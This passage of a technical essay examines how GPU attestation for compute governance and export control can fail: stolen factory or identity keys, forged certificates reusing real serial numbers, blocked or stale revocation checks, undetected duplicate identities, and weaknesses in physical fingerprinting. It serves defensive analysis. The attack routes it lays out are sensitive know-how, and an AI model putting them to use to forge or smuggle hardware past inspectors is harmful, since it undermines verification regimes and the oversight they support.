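An HSM protects the signing key well but will sign any request that appears to come from an authorised machine. Palmer recommends HSMs that meet at least level 2 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Level 2 requires seals or similar features that show tampering, while level 3 adds defences that respond to it. Level 2 seems too low for a factory that a foreign intelligence service might target.

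The Open Compute Project requires makers to provision devices in a trusted facility and disclose whether they inject the unique device secret (UDS), the identity key, both or neither. An inspector should ask for that disclosure, because it shows who could have kept a copy. Palmer advises designers to assume that attackers have fully compromised the factory's network, which is a good reason to encrypt and authenticate every message between the chip and the hardware security module (HSM).

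Split control means that no one person can approve a certificate. Apple uses it for the servers in Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing users' AI requests. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company photographs the components in high resolution before it seals each server. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams compare records from independent sources while an observer from outside Apple watches. The server gets its certificate only after this check. This is strong protection against a single dishonest employee. A chip factory couldn't repeat this process for every die, but it could require several people to approve each batch before its certificates become valid.

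Public logs make secret certificates harder to use. Browser makers already expect website certificates to appear in public logs, and a chipmaker could do the same for device certificates. The log's operator hashes the certificates in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the final hash. For 10 million certificates, the proof needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

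If verifiers reject certificates that lack proof of inclusion in a public log, someone with a stolen factory key must also enter the forged certificate in the log, where others can see it. Somebody must then notice that no real chip corresponds to the entry. Outsiders also need to compare the final hashes they have received, because the log's operator could otherwise show different logs to different people. Makers may object that a complete log would reveal how many chips they produce.

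Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger that Apple now keeps of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which runs partly on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* goes further and allows chips to use self-signed certificates, which a verifier looks up in a registry. This removes the factory CA's signing key as a target, but anyone who can add entries to the registry can still create identities, so OpenTitan requires the registry to authenticate everyone who adds an entry.

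A simpler check is to compare the number of keys certified with the number of chips made. Suppose a factory's HSM signs certificates for 100,040 different public keys in a month. If the factory shipped 96,000 chips, scrapped 3,500 and has 500 in stock, 40 certified keys have no corresponding chip. Palmer recommends auditing the number of certificates and the numbers of finished and scrapped parts. The auditor should count public keys instead of certificates, because a chip that is tested twice may legitimately receive two certificates for one key.

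An insider could explain the missing 40 by claiming that the factory scrapped 3,540 chips, so the auditor has to see the scrapped chips. A scrapped chip that already has a certificate could also still sign reports. Caliptra can wipe the secrets in a chip's fuses when the chip enters its "scrap" state. Counting doesn't help against someone who has stolen the signing key and uses it elsewhere, because the factory's HSM doesn't record those signatures.

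A customer can limit how long it depends on the factory. The draft from the Open Compute Project describes how data-centre operators can issue their own certificates when devices arrive. They have to trust the maker's certificate then, but if someone steals the factory's key a year later, the forgeries won't have the operator's certificate. An inspector's list of public keys gives the same protection. Neither helps if a thief copied the chip's secret before delivery. Caliptra's owner-supplied random bits help in that case only if the owner can be sure, while installing them, that the replies come from the real chip.

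Requiring evidence from two manufacturers is a better protection against a government compelling one of them. For components that could leak users' data, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to compromise both. However, the companies behind Apple's system are Google, Intel and NVIDIA, all American, so a Chinese inspector might worry that one government could compel all three.

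Flashbots suggests postponing key generation until the chip reaches its operator or someone verifies it, so that nobody who handled the chip earlier can have copied the key. Two rival states could adapt this by having inspectors from both sides watch each GPU generate a new key, then add the public half to a shared list. The states would no longer need to trust the factory's certificate or record-keeping, though they would still have to trust the chip's design, including the random number generator that produced the key.

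## Revocation, duplicate detection and physical fingerprints

A chipmaker can tell verifiers to stop accepting a stolen key. This is usually done through revocation, in which the issuer of the key's certificate declares that the certificate should no longer be trusted. Revocation works only if the issuer learns of the theft and verifiers check whether the certificate has been revoked before relying on it. NVIDIA's device-certificate site has a page for reporting compromised keys, but nobody will report a theft that goes undetected.

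### Asking whether a certificate is still good

NVIDIA opened its online status service in July 2023, starting with the H100, and added its switch chips a year later, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard that web browsers have also used to check websites' certificates. For each certificate in a GPU's chain, the exchange goes like this:

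1. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and public key. It can add a nonce.
2. The service looks up the certificate and chooses one of three answers: "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
3. The service adds the time, the period for which the answer is valid and any nonce, then signs the reply.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce before acting on the answer.

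"Good" means that NVIDIA has not revoked a certificate with that serial number. "Unknown" means that the service can't provide the certificate's status. By default, NVIDIA's verifier accepts only a "good" response with a matching nonce, according to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*.

A verifier that rejects certificates with an "unknown" status could catch some forgeries, if the service has a record of every serial number NVIDIA has issued. A thief with a factory authority's key can get around this by putting a real GPU's serial number in a forged certificate. The verifier's request doesn't include the GPU's public key, so the service would return the real GPU's status, "good". If NVIDIA later revoked that serial number to stop the forgery, verifiers would reject the real GPU too.

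The nonce matters because replies stay valid for some time, 24 hours in an example NVIDIA publishes. Without a nonce, an operator could save a "good" reply just before a revocation and use it for almost another day. The command in that example omits the nonce and doesn't check the reply's signature, so it is suitable only for showing the format.

An attacker could also steal the key that the service uses to sign its replies. In the example, the key's certificate is valid for three years and carries a standard marking that exempts it from revocation checks, because verifiers would otherwise have to rely on the service to check its own certificate. A thief could therefore sign "good" replies until that certificate expired, but only about certificates issued by the same authority. In the example, that authority certifies reference values for the H100, so the thief could not use the key to make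 a revoked GPU appear valid.

### Who decides about a held certificate

NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which is a revocation it can later lift. For the certificates behind its reference measurements, a hold only means that the driver or firmware is an early-access version, and a developer testing that version may want to accept the certificate anyway. NVIDIA doesn't define what a hold means for a GPU's identity certificate, but it could mean that NVIDIA suspects a problem and is still investigating.

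By default, the verifier rejects a certificate that is on hold, but whoever runs it can change a setting to allow holds. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to an older verification tool, describes the equivalent option as applying to the certificates in reference manifests. The newer setting's name and description are more general, so it isn't clear whether it would also allow a GPU whose identity certificate is on hold.

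Customers can still reject certificates on hold when the verifier is set to allow them. NVIDIA includes a warning in the results when a certificate is on hold, and gives the reason for any revocation separately for the GPU's chain and for each manifest's chain. A customer can therefore write a rule that accepts early-access firmware but rejects any GPU with a hold on its own chain. The sample rule in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* checks only the device type and the measurement result, so a customer who copied it would accept any hold the verifier had been set to allow.

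### Closed networks and old replies

A verifier that can't reach the status service can't learn of new revocations. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists separate error codes that the company's remote service returns for a failed query, a revoked certificate and an unknown one. Customers need to treat all three as failures. If their software accepted a GPU whenever the query failed, an operator could get a revoked GPU accepted by blocking the connection.

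Strict checking makes customers depend on NVIDIA's servers, though. An outage could stop them from starting work on sound GPUs, and a verifier on an isolated network would always time out. NVIDIA also announced that from 15 August 2025 it would slow requests to its attestation services from anyone without an API key, a code that identifies the account behind each request. A foreign inspector with thousands of GPUs to check would therefore need an account with the company.

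Saving replies reduces the number of queries. NVIDIA's software can keep each reply until its validity period ends or until a shorter limit set by the user, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. A saved reply can't contain a fresh nonce, so the user has to switch off the nonce check. In that case NVIDIA recommends an encrypted connection, which makes it harder for someone on the network to substitute an old reply but doesn't prevent cheating by the person who controls the saved replies.

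NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which keeps reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for systems with no outside connection, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Someone still has to bring new data into such a site. If replies are valid for a day and deliveries arrive once a week, the site must either stop attesting GPUs for six days out of seven or accept expired replies.

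Choosing who maintains this data is also a security decision. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers confidential-computing deployments, assigns the local store to the platform's operator and security team. That is convenient for a company protecting its own models, but an inspector should keep a separate copy, because an operator could withhold the update that revokes a stolen key. The old reply's expiry time would limit the deception only if the verifier had a reliable clock, and the operator of a closed network might control that clock too.

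### How far each compromise reaches

The repair depends on where in the certificate chain the stolen key belongs.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can fake | Repair | Honest chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | One chip running one firmware version | Update the firmware, then reject the old version | Chips that haven't updated |
| Identity key or other fused secret | One chip running any firmware | Revoke its certificate and replace the chip | One |
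| Factory authority's key | Any number of chips that don't exist | Revoke the authority and issue new certificates for its real chips | Every chip the authority certified |
| Root key | Any number of chips and authorities | Put a new root in every verifier and issue new certificates to the authorities | Every chip under that root |

A stolen root key does the most damage, but for the H100 it might be easier to recover from than a stolen factory key. The driver supplies the certificates above the GPU's own, so NVIDIA could create a new root, certify the existing model authorities with it and distribute the new certificates in a driver update. The certificates inside the GPUs would still work because the factory authorities' keys would not change.

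Each verifier's owner would also have to replace the stored root. The status service couldn't replace it for them, because the thief could use the old root to certify a false status service. Any verifier that missed the update would keep accepting forgeries.

### The cost of revoking a factory authority

If a factory key is stolen, revoking it also invalidates the certificates it signed for genuine GPUs. In a hypothetical case, an authority has certified 50,000 H100s and a thief uses its key to certify 200 fake ones. A verifier checks the status of every certificate in the chain, so revoking the authority makes all 50,200 fail. The genuine GPUs, worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, would still work, but customers who require attestation would refuse them.

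NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide advises anyone whose GPU has a revoked certificate in its chain to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. This is reasonable for one GPU with a stolen key, but if a factory authority were revoked, it would mean replacing 50,000 GPUs that have nothing wrong with them.

Revoking only the false certificates would be cheaper if NVIDIA could find them all, but the thief can sign new ones on a private computer at any time.

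A better repair would be to certify the real GPUs again. NVIDIA could take the public keys it recorded at the factory, sign a new certificate for each under a new authority, and publish them through its Device Identity Service, where verifiers can already look up certificates. Nobody would have to touch the GPUs. But NVIDIA would have to know which keys are real, and it couldn't rely on the dates in the old certificates, because a thief can backdate a forgery. It would need a record that the thief couldn't have altered, such as a public log or a list made before the theft.

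If more authorities shared the work of issuing certificates, revoking one would affect fewer devices. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists at least two authorities for a single model of switch tray.

### SGX.Fail and slow revocation

An issuer has a strong reason to delay a revocation that would reject many uncompromised machines. Owners need time to install a patch, and their machines would fail attestation if the issuer stopped trusting the unpatched version first. Attackers can exploit the flaw during the delay.

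The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that vulnerable machines using Intel's SGX, an older technology for running protected programs, kept their trusted status "months after disclosure". It cites SGX.Fail, a 2022 research project, and the ÆPIC Leak from the same year. During those months, a customer could check every signature correctly and still send data to a machine with a publicly known flaw. SGX is a processor technology, so this doesn't show how quickly NVIDIA would act, but NVIDIA would face the same conflict.

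A customer or inspector can set their own deadline for a patch and refuse older versions after it, without waiting for the maker. This doesn't work for a secret in the fuses, because no patch can change it. In March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted one such secret, the "SGX Global Wrapping Key", from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. If all these processors share the key, as its name implies, a verifier would have to reject the whole family to be safe.

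### One identity in two places

Someone must suspect a key before revoking it, and duplicate detection can give them a reason to. A chip can't travel from Tokyo to Frankfurt in five minutes, so if the same identity key is used to answer challenges in both cities within that time, either someone has relayed a challenge or a second machine has the key.

Verifiers can detect that a stolen key is in use on several devices only if they compare records. A thief could use one stolen H100 key to deceive 500 cloud customers, and each customer would see a single, apparently sound GPU. NVIDIA is well placed to detect this through its remote service, which already stores a hash of each device's public key to reject repeated nonces. But NVIDIA doesn't describe any check for duplicate identities, and its status replies have no field for reporting a duplicate. Customers who use local verifiers would also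 have to submit their results for comparison, which would reveal something about where and when they work.

Duplicate detection fails if the original GPU never attests. In the export example, the operator sells a GPU to a buyer in Shanghai and leaves a copy of its key on a server in Tokyo. The buyer only wants to train models and has no reason to attest the GPU, so the Tokyo server is the only machine using the identity and no duplicate appears. The same is true if the thief destroyed the GPU to get the key. This is a serious weakness for export control, because a smuggler can easily tell a buyer not to switch on attestation.

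A duplicate alert doesn't show which machine is the original, because both can sign equally well. Revoking the certificate stops the copy but also blocks the honest owner's device, and a thief might deliberately trigger an alert to get a competitor's GPU rejected. A temporary hold would be a fairer first response while someone examines the hardware.

### How many false chips a stolen key can support

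Even when duplicate detection doesn't reveal the theft, it limits what the thief can do. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 GPUs but has only 900, plus three keys extracted from GPUs it has sold. The other 100 boards are cheap computers in H100 cases. The inspector challenges all 1,000 boards in one round and allows each identity to appear only once. Timing checks have ruled out relaying challenges to the sold GPUs.

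The 900 real GPUs use their own identities. Three of the false boards can use the stolen keys, and the rest have to repeat an identity or fail, so the inspector counts 903 distinct identities instead of 1,000. In general, *k* stolen keys support at most *k* false chips at a time, and fewer if any of the GPUs they were stolen from are also answering.

An operator with a stolen factory key has no such limit, because they can create a new identity for every false board. The table shows how many false boards could pass under different rules.

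| Stolen key | Repeats allowed | Each identity once | Each identity once, and only if registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three device identity keys | Any number | 3 | 3 |
| One factory authority's key | Any number | Any number | None |

The last column assumes that the inspector registered the real GPUs before the forgeries existed and that the three stolen keys are on the list. The rule must also cover every site at the same time. If inspectors visited Tokyo on Monday and Osaka on Tuesday, the operator could use the same three keys in both cities.

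### Recognising the chip itself

Physical fingerprinting is meant to recognise a chip without a stored key. Like a physical unclonable function (PUF), it relies on slight differences between circuits. A PUF turns these differences into a secret inside the chip, whereas a fingerprinting program measures them and sends the measurements to the verifier.

The method first attracted attention as a threat to privacy. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed in *DRAWNAPART* that a web page could distinguish computers with the same model of GPU by timing small drawing tasks. They collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from more than 2,500 volunteers' devices over several months. Adding the GPU timings to an existing tracking method let them follow a typical device for up to 67% longer. This is good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ in ways that can be measured even from a web browser.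 Inspectors have a harder task, because a GPU's owner may be trying to deceive them and the fingerprint has to last for years.

Tee and Happel propose replacing keys with fingerprints in location checks. Their program records the order in which a GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, reach a shared counter. An H200 GPU has 132 of these units. In each one, a single thread (a sequence of instructions) waits briefly, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows how many other threads got there first. The program repeats this many times, and the numbers from all the units form the fingerprint.

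A fixed fingerprint would be easy to copy, because an operator could record it once and replay it after selling the GPU. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, which determines the threads and the delays, so different seeds give different fingerprints. Before the GPU is sold, the verifier runs the program with many seeds and stores the results. Later, it sends one of those seeds that it has not sent before and compares the reply with the stored result.

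The comparison is simple. The distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* is the sum of the differences between their entries:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + …

Suppose GPU A's stored fingerprint is (3, 1, 2), GPU B's is (1, 3, 2), and a new reply is (3, 2, 1). The distance to A is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and the distance to B is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the reply probably came from A.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two for testing. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

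These are promising results for 24 GPUs, but an inspector may have to check thousands. At 98.8% accuracy, 12 out of 1,000 honest GPUs would fail a single-run test, and accuracy would probably fall as more GPUs with similar fingerprints were added to the list. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs for each GPU. Their test always matched a GPU to the closest of the 24 registered ones, so it didn't measure how often a verifier would accept an unregistered GPU, which is the error that matters most when someone swaps a chip.

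The 480 runs total about 23 minutes of computing, which is too little to show how fingerprints change with age. Tee and Happel say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. If a GPU's fingerprint drifts, the verifier could mistake the GPU for a replacement. The verifier might correct for the drift or register the GPU again, but re-registration would give a dishonest operator an opportunity to substitute a different one.

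### Faster chips and simulated chips

The 2.9-second running time is a problem for a location check because a small speedup could hide a large move. An operator who made the program 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, which at 100 kilometres per millisecond is enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. A 7% speedup would hide a move to anywhere on Earth. A practical location check would need a much shorter program or very good evidence that nobody could speed it up.

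An attacker might also predict a GPU's fingerprints without still having the GPU. The operator could run the program with millions of seeds before selling the GPU, then train a model on the results. The scheme is secure only if no such model can answer accurately and quickly enough. Tee and Happel have not shown this, and they acknowledge that doing so would require testers to try repeatedly to break the method. The details of the GPU's design are secret, so they developed the program largely by trial and error, which makes the program's security hard to prove.

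One proposal is to develop many different fingerprinting programs and keep some in reserve, so that an operator who can fake the results of the known programs might still fail the next challenge. But the verifier needs each GPU's results from a reserve program before the GPU is sold, and the operator must not see that program during registration, or they could study it.

### A database worth stealing

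Stored fingerprints create a risk that public keys don't, because anyone who stole the list of unused seeds and expected results could answer the challenges without any GPU. Attackers reached a similar store of seeds at RSA. Two rival states could not safely share one list, because either could leak the answers to its own operators. Each would need to register the GPUs with its own secret seeds.

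Registration also takes time, since the verifier can use each seed only once. A daily challenge for five years needs about 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registering one GPU would take almost 12 hours. A factory or inspector could register many GPUs at once, but registration would still be far slower than recording a public key.

### Topology certificates

In June 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposed a different kind of fingerprint for customers who rent GPUs that offer no attestation, including gaming cards. The customer runs a program that measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. The resulting map depends on the chip's layout and on small differences between chips. The program puts hashes of its code, settings and results into a small file, the topology certificate, which a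 verifier can check without a GPU.

The map was stable over short periods. The researchers recorded 358 maps on an RTX 5090 gaming card during six hours under full load, and every one had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The typical variation for a processing unit was 0.09 clock cycles. This is better evidence of stability under load than Tee and Happel provide, but it comes from one card on one day.

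The evidence for telling chips apart is much weaker. The program distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with 170 and 188 active processing units, so a verifier could separate them by counting the units. The proposal relies on earlier research for its claim that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. In the 1,000-GPU example, where the operator replaces H100s with other H100s, the experiment gives little reason to expect the map to expose the swap.

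The map is more useful for checking a GPU's model. The H200's processing units divided into two groups of 66, and a unit took 31 cycles longer to access the other group's part of the memory system. The Blackwell B200's units divided into two groups of 74, matching the two dies in its package. The older V100 showed no division. The map would therefore make it hard for a cloud company to rent out V100s as B200s undetected.

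A dishonest host could still replay an old map. The hashes show that the file has not changed since it was created, but not that its numbers came from a GPU. Tee and Happel's seeds make the expected map different each time. The published certificate has no equivalent, so a host that had seen one map could supply it again from another computer. This weakens the proposal's argument that the fingerprint prevents relays. The proposal itself recommends the maker's attestation wherever a GPU supports it.

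### A supplement to keys

Fingerprints can't yet replace device identity keys, and even perfect accuracy would leave some problems unsolved. A fingerprint doesn't show which firmware a GPU is running. It can't sign a key exchange, so a customer can't use it to ensure that only the recognised GPU can decrypt the data. The fingerprinting program also runs on a machine whose owner may have changed the driver.

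As a supplement to device keys, though, a fingerprint would make key theft less useful. An operator that had copied a GPU's key and sold the GPU could still sign on a server in Tokyo, but unless it could simulate the GPU, it would need the real one to produce each fingerprint. It would have to relay every challenge to the buyer, who would have to keep the GPU connected and interrupt its work for about three seconds each time. Forged factory certificates would also fail if the inspector had registered the real GPUs' fingerprints before the forgeries appeared.

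The method looks most practical for on-site inspections, where the inspector can use an isolated computer, control the clock speed and temperature, and run the program as often as necessary. The inspector does not have to infer a distance from the running time. If two owners of GPUs with the same identity each claimed to have the original, the test could help settle the dispute, provided someone had registered the original GPU before the key leaked.
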